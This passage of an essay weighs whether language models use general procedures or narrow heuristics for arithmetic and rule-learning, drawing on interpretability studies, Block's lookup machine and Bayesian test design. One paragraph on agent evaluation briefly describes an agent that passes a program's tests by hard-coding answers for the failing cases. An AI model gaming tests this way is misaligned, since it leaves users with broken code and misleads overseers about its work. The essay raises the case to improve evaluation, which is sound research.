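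In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. For the other two models, the main evidence that they add by rotation is that a helix for the sum appears at the last position. This evidence is less direct, because a large set of rules about ranges and remainders could produce the same helix without any single operation that resembles a rotation.

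### Two descriptions of the same sums

The heuristics and the dial may be the same computation described at different scales. A neuron that responds to a remainder of 2 on division by 5 detects one position on a five-position dial, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 detects the part of the pattern that grows steadily. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helices also describe the activity of individual neurons, which fits this interpretation. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that periodic features were only part of a more complex mechanism.

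Whether dial-turning counts as an algorithm depends on which part of the definition matters more. It applies the same operation to every pair of numbers, unlike a collection of unrelated rules. But a general procedure has to work for numbers of any size, and this one doesn't carry from column to column and can't extend to numbers that take up several tokens. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, with a sharp break at 100. It got 23 per cent of additions right in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300, against 80.5 per cent for numbers up to 99. Some of that difference may come from the wording of the prompts, but a drop this large suggests a method with a limited range. Dial-turning is closest to the networks that compute parity exactly up to a fixed length.

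The behavioural tests would not have settled the dispute. A ten-position dial and rules about last digits would both fail on base-9 sums, so an altered-rule test would give the same result for either. Neither mechanism covers numbers too long for one token, so a length test would not separate them either. Together, these tests would correctly show that the model has no fully general procedure for addition, but not what it has instead. The pattern of errors might help, because a badly read dial should give wrong last digits on sums of every size, whereas a weak rule for one range should cause errors in that range.

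Both studies cover immediate answers to very short problems by models released between 2021 and 2024. A model that writes out its working and calculates digit by digit could use a different method for the same sum, so the findings do not show how reasoning models add.

### When internal patterns predict a rule

An explanation of a circuit should predict what the network will do with inputs that the researchers did not use to find the circuit. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small Transformers that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening brackets. Under the nesting rule, closing brackets must also never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from left to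 right.

All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary strings. The experimenters then tested them on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, 28 rejected at least nine out of ten, and the rest rejected some but fewer than nine out of ten.

Eighteen single-layer networks instead accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would score only about 75 per cent on ordinary strings, so the networks must have judged those in another way. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs.

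This matters for every test that relies on recognisable errors, such as counting four legs on a five-legged dog. Even when a system's errors on altered questions follow a crude rule, a different method may have produced its correct answers to ordinary questions, as happened in these networks. The system may use the crude rule only when its usual method fails, as a person who cannot follow a calculation may start to guess.

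Li and colleagues next looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the networks processed ordinary strings. In some networks, at the end of the string, an attention head separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the badly nested strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

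The training settings, such as the number of layers, predicted a network's rule even better than the head did. The settings ranked a nesting network above a non-nesting one 95 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the head and 50 per cent for chance. The head was better only for networks with settings that the predictor had not seen before, where it scored 73 per cent and the settings 54 per cent. That case is more useful in practice, because nobody has hundreds of retrained copies of a commercial model to learn from.

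However, the head need not be part of the procedure. Li and colleagues made all the heads in a network attend equally to every earlier token. After this ablation, networks with heads that had always attended to the positions that broke the nesting rule followed the rule less closely. Networks with heads that had attended to those positions only if the whole string ended with a surplus of closing brackets followed it more closely. The attention pattern of these heads had therefore predicted the rule while making the networks follow it less closely.

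Ablation can also mislead. It reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but greatly changed the networks' behaviour on new ones. Other components may have compensated on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, a component whose removal changes nothing on ordinary questions may still matter on others. Dai and Fan had a related problem in their counting study, where an internal signal they had fitted to correctly counted rows stopped tracking the count in longer ones.

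In a second experiment, 79 larger networks turned statements into questions. In every training sentence, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main one. The rules differ for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the main auxiliary correctly gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" An attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted which rule a network would use, but ablating it barely changed the answers. Li and colleagues therefore present the harmful heads in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, but do not claim that they are common. They also accept that single heads may matter less in larger models and that readable patterns are harder to find outside artificial tasks.

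### How training data selects the route

The starting weights decided how Gatmiry and colleagues' networks sorted, and the number of layers and a training penalty on large weights influenced which rule the bracket networks learned. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how the variety of the training examples can have a similar effect.

Their network reads a string of random tokens in which a special trigger token appears twice, and it has to output the token that followed the trigger the first time. One solution is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, which works wherever the trigger stands. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. But every training string had as many filler tokens before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer was always in the middle of the string.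 With three filler tokens in each place, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A network can therefore get every training example right by learning positions and ignoring the trigger.

Kawata and colleagues prove which solution wins in a simplified one-layer network. It depends on the quantity

*R* = max(*q*ₗ/ℓ) / Σ(*q*ₗ/ℓ),

where *q*ₗ is the share of training strings with ℓ filler tokens in each place. If all strings have the same number, *R* is 1. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 8, *R* is about 0.27. When *R* is small enough, the network copies by content and handles strings with unequal amounts of filler. When it is too large, the network uses positions and fails on some of them. The threshold is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of different trigger tokens, so a task with more triggers needs more varied training.

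This happens because each string length teaches a different link between positions, so training on varied lengths splits the positional shortcut into many weak links. Strings of every length strengthen the link between the trigger and the token after it, although using more kinds of trigger splits that link too. A network trained on one length still contained a weak form of the general mechanism, but the positional shortcut overpowered it. Asking whether such a network has a general procedure or a shortcut is therefore misleading, because it has both and the test shows which is stronger.

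The proof assumes that training consists of one large update to each of two sets of weights, and that each token already includes information about the token before it. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer network in the ordinary way. More varied strings again led it to copy by content, but the change between solutions was less sharp than in the theory.

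## How far behaviour can identify an internal procedure

Companies do not publish the parameters of most commercial models, so outsiders cannot switch off components of these models as Gatmiry and colleagues did with their sorting networks. They can see only the models' answers, and any finite set of answers is consistent with many procedures. A program that correctly adds numbers of up to 50 digits and returns zero for anything longer passes every test that stops at 50 digits. A test with longer numbers would reveal the failure. But no number of sums would distinguish a column adder from a program that converts both numbers to binary, adds them and converts the result back, because the two programs always give the same answer.

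### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block describes an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's replies make sense. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything said so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge types within the hour, yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

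Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) brings it into the debate about today's systems. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the argument, claiming that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes.

Block considered the objection that his machine is impossible because, by a rough estimate, there are about 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That answer is fair for his purpose, but someone who wants to know how an actual system works can disregard procedures that no physical system could use.

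*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle whether language models use representations, internal states that stand for something else as a map stands for a city. The argument does not depend on impossible machines. In the paper's example, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school, which she has never driven to from where she is. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or taken every right turn, a habit that happens to lead to the school. If she arrives without them, she may still have had a good map but found all the roads closed.

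An observer who knew more than the outcome could better distinguish the explanations. Trying every road would usually take a long time, and a single left turn would rule out a habit of always turning right. Yetman is right that no one piece of behaviour proves which method Maha used, but the three explanations need not stay equally good as observations accumulate. Yetman also accepts that tests on unfamiliar inputs can make some explanations highly implausible.

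### What storage and training data rule out

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, objects to Block's machine because of its size. A Turing test is a typed conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Suppose the judge draws *k* conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If the machine could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of such a good result would be less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A good result on the sample is therefore strong evidence about how the machine would reply in conversations that nobody has tried.

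A machine that stores its replies also needs room for conversations no one has tried, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length. Shieber estimates that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits. A table of that size can cover conversations of about 670 bits. At one bit per character, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for signal travel time, which reduces the limit to a few seconds.

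Language models have much tighter limits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a network could predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. The networks had between about 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters and stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it can store about 29 billion bits.

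A table of all 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers needs about 14 bits for each answer, or roughly 1.1 billion bits. This is only 4 per cent of the model's capacity, so size alone does not rule out such a table. For five-digit numbers, the table needs about 140 billion bits, five times the model's capacity. Storing each pair of numbers only once would still take more than twice the capacity. Training data sets a tighter limit than capacity, because a model cannot recall the answer to a sum that was not in its training data.

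Researchers who control the training data can withhold examples to test whether a model relies on memorised ones. In an experiment that Yetman recounts, a network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The experimenters then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the possible games. On ordinary games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99 per cent with the full data, a result that stored games cannot explain.

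These limits rule out the lookup table but not most heuristics. Narrow rules need little memory and give answers to questions the system has never met. An adder that checks only three columns to the right for a carry needs no more memory for 50 digits than for five. Block himself suggested a machine that combined a smaller store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with set phrases.

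Shieber's sampling argument has a similar gap, because it covers only the kind of question the judge samples. One-stage sorting networks would correctly sort any realistic number of random lists of 16 numbers and still fail on 16 consecutive numbers.

### Weighing the evidence

Since proof is out of reach, we can ask how much a result should change our opinion. Bayes' rule gives the answer for two rival explanations:

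odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the solver uses heuristics ÷ chance of the result if it uses a general procedure).

This example uses invented probabilities and starts with even odds that a solver is heuristic or general. On an altered-rule test without controls, a heuristic solver's score drops with probability 0.9. A general solver's score drops with probability 0.4, because it may misunderstand the rule or make mistakes on the extra work. Better controls cut the general solver's probability to 0.1. The last row covers a different test, which changes only the names in a problem. A general solver passes it with probability 0.9 and a heuristic solver with probability 0.5.

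| Result | Chance if heuristic | Chance if general | Belief in heuristics afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score drops, no controls | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Score drops, good controls | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Score holds when names change | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the odds become 0.9 to 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.9/1.3, or 0.69. The controls make the drop more informative by removing other reasons for it, without changing what the heuristic solver does. The pass in the last row raises belief in the general procedure only from 0.50 to 0.64, since many heuristics also pass when the names change.

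The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. After the controlled drop, someone who initially gave heuristics a probability of 0.2 would raise it to 0.69, while someone who started at 0.5 would raise it to 0.90.

The calculation is only as good as its list of explanations. "General procedure" covers both an any-base adder and a column adder with ten built in, and the second fails in base 9. If half of our belief in a general procedure belongs to the fixed-base adder, the chance of a drop in accuracy under a general procedure rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and a drop that persists under the controls raises belief in heuristics only to 0.62. Better controls cannot fix this, so the experimenter needs another test on which the fixed-base adder and the heuristics should perform differently, such as longer sums in base 10.

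Experimenters rarely state how likely each candidate procedure is to produce a given test result, but they can estimate this by giving the test to solvers whose procedure they know. The estimates may not carry over to other tasks, since failing a length test pointed to opposite solutions in Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting and minimum-finding tasks.

### Two tests with one weakness

Suppose a system's score drops on two uncontrolled tests, and on each test a drop has probability 0.9 if the system uses heuristics and 0.4 if it uses an algorithm. If the results are independent given either procedure, we can multiply the two likelihood ratios. If the odds were even beforehand, they become about 5 to 1 in favour of heuristics, which is a probability of 0.84.

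But both tests may need the same incidental skill, such as keeping one's place in a printed list. Suppose one general solver in three lacks that skill and fails both tests, while the others fail each test independently one time in ten. The chance that a general solver fails a given test is still 0.4, but the chance that it fails both is 0.34, instead of the 0.16 it would be if the failures were independent. Even if a heuristic solver's failures are independent, two drops raise the probability of a heuristic only to 0.70, barely more than one drop did.

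Lewis and Mitchell's many reshuffled alphabets are closer to one test than to several, because a solver that loses its place in one printed alphabet will probably lose it in the next. Shieber's error bounds also assume that the judge samples independently. Asking a thousand questions of the same type makes the score more precise but does not remove a weakness that affects them all. A second test adds more if a general solver would have to fail it for a different reason. Adding in base 9, for instance, does not involve searching a printed list.

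### Procedures unlike ours

A system may pass well-designed tests using a method that no person would use. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any substantial difference from human strategy shows that a solution lacks generality. They argue that what matters is whether the system has a robust strategy that extends to new cases. On this view, the method of addition that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, which resembles turning dials, is not less general just because people don't add that way.

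Block agrees that a system can be intelligent even if its internal processes are unlike ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he says that denying them intelligence would be crude chauvinism. He excludes one kind of process from counting as intelligent, but he does not require intelligent systems to work as humans do.

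Millière and Rathkopf reject the lookup table because it cannot handle new sums. Block also rejects it, but for a different reason. Millière and Rathkopf's reason would not exclude Block's machine within its hour, because no conversation within that time is new to it. They would have to call the machine competent within that hour or add a condition about how it works. They do not face that choice with real systems, since a table without gaps is too large to build.

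Avoiding chauvinism also means giving a model no extra credit for resembling humans. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 made human-like mistakes on letter puzzles, but those mistakes do not make its procedure more general. A test can also miss a capacity by requiring a human style of response. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that cannot answer a question about another person's false belief in the required format, but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations.

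### One line, a scale or a mixture

A procedure is either general or not, depending on whether it gives the right answer for every input. Actual solvers are harder to classify, because they are finite and their robustness depends on which inputs one considers. Yetman points out that the right-turn rule, for example, is reliable in one town and useless in another.

Wu and colleagues prefer a continuum from reciting to reasoning. That suits the many systems that do fairly well on altered rules, but a single scale cannot rank every pair of solvers. Adding on dials handles all pairs of numbers up to 99 in the same way but does not extend to long numbers. The adder that looks three columns to the right extends to any length but gets long chains of carries wrong. Which is more general depends on whether the tester cares more about length or about carries.

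One system can also contain several procedures. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned addition with remainders, as on a clock face. It first memorised its training examples, then learned a general method, and finally discarded what it had memorised. Millière and Rathkopf add that, before the last stage, the memorised answers still lowered the network's score on new sums. During that period the network had both a general procedure and stored answers, so neither description alone is correct. Some of the bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained also seem to have judged familiar strings by one method and unfamiliar ones by another.

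Experimenters should therefore ask which procedure produced the answers to a particular kind of input. If per-item consistency is much higher than chance, the solver probably handles only some kinds of question reliably. The experimenter should then look for what the solved questions have in common before reporting an overall verdict.

### Behavioural tests beside circuit analysis

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that behavioural tests of agents, which act over many steps, have their own use even where researchers can look inside the system. In one example, two agents repair a program so that it passes all its tests, one by hard-coding answers for the failing cases and the other by correcting the underlying fault. Both get the same score, so the score does not identify the strategy. A behavioural test adds a measurement that differs whenever the strategy does, such as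 the size and structure of the changes to the code.

Cherep and colleagues regard circuit analysis as a complement to behavioural tests. It can support strong causal claims about one system, but those claims are hard to generalise across tasks and settings. Researchers can use behavioural tests to find a pattern, then circuit analysis to investigate what produces it. The bracket networks support this division of work, because only a test on new strings revealed how much ablation had changed their behaviour.

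The definition works for strategies that show up in actions. It is too demanding if the aim is to identify the internal procedure, because measuring answers cannot distinguish a column adder from a program that works in binary.

A system can also do well on one behavioural test for an uninteresting reason. Cherep and colleagues cite a walking controller that follows a fixed rhythm and ignores its sensors. It kept working when the sensors became noisy, while learned controllers got much worse. For the same reason, a solver that ignores all details passes a test that changes only irrelevant ones. It would be useful to add a test in which the controller needs its sensors, such as one with a sudden push.

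### A combined test of addition

Addition suits a combined test because the rule, length and wording can change independently. One design uses two bases (10 and 9), four lengths (2, 4, 8 and 16 digits) and two forms (a bare sum and a short story), giving 16 combinations with 200 new sums each. Testing the changes together matters because a solver may handle long sums in base 10 and short sums in base 9 but fail on long sums in base 9.

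The rule change needs sums that are equally hard in both bases. If every digit is between 0 and 8, and no column's digits add up to 8 or 9, a sum carries in the same columns in both bases. One example is 638 + 714, which is 1352 in base 10 and 1453 in base 9. At least one column must carry, or the two answers will be the same. Wu and colleagues' question about the next number can serve as the comprehension check if the experimenter scores numbers ending in 8 and numbers ending in 0 separately.

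Tests with long sums should check that the model can find the digits by asking it to copy out both numbers and name the pair of digits in a given column. The model also needs enough room to write out the longest calculation. Random sums seldom contain long runs of carries, so the test needs a further set that does. A carry passes through a column whose digits add up to 9 in base 10 but to 8 in base 9, so these sums must use different digits in the two bases. Short examples are 456 + 547 = 1003 in base 10 and 456 + 437 = 1004 in base 9.

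The word problems should use the same numbers as the bare sums, so that the arithmetic is no harder. To check reading separately, the tester can ask which numbers to add without asking for the total. People should answer a sample of all the questions, with the same instructions and examples as the model. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment on deeply nested sentences in which people, who had training and feedback, did better than models, which had neither. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

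Before running the test, the experimenter should write down what each plausible solver would do:

| Solver | Long sums, base 10 | Long carries, base 10 | Short sums, base 9 | Long sums, base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of short sums | No entry | No entry | Base-10 answer | No entry |
| Base-10 adder that looks three columns to the right | Nearly all right | Wrong | Base-10 answer | Base-10 answer |
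| Base-10 column adder | Right | Right | Base-10 answer | Base-10 answer |
| Any-base adder with rare slips | Slow decline | Slow decline | Nearly all right | Same slow decline |
| Solver that converts to base 10 and back | Right | Right | Mostly right | Faster decline than in base 10 |

The story form has no column because all five solvers should do as well on it as on the bare sums if they read it correctly. A drop despite correct reading would suggest a solver missing from the list, perhaps one that chooses the operation from the wording.

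Wrong answers are also worth recording. A solver that used base 10 throughout would answer 1352 to 638 + 714 in base 9. An answer of 1353 or 1452 suggests that the solver changed base partway through, because one of the two columns that carry follows base 9 and the other follows base 10.

Errors can even help distinguish the column adder from the program that works in binary. An error in one decimal column typically makes the answer wrong by an amount such as 10 or 300, while an error in one binary place makes it wrong by an amount such as 64 or 1,024. If neither program makes errors, this evidence is unavailable, so the most accurate solvers are the hardest to tell apart by their answers.
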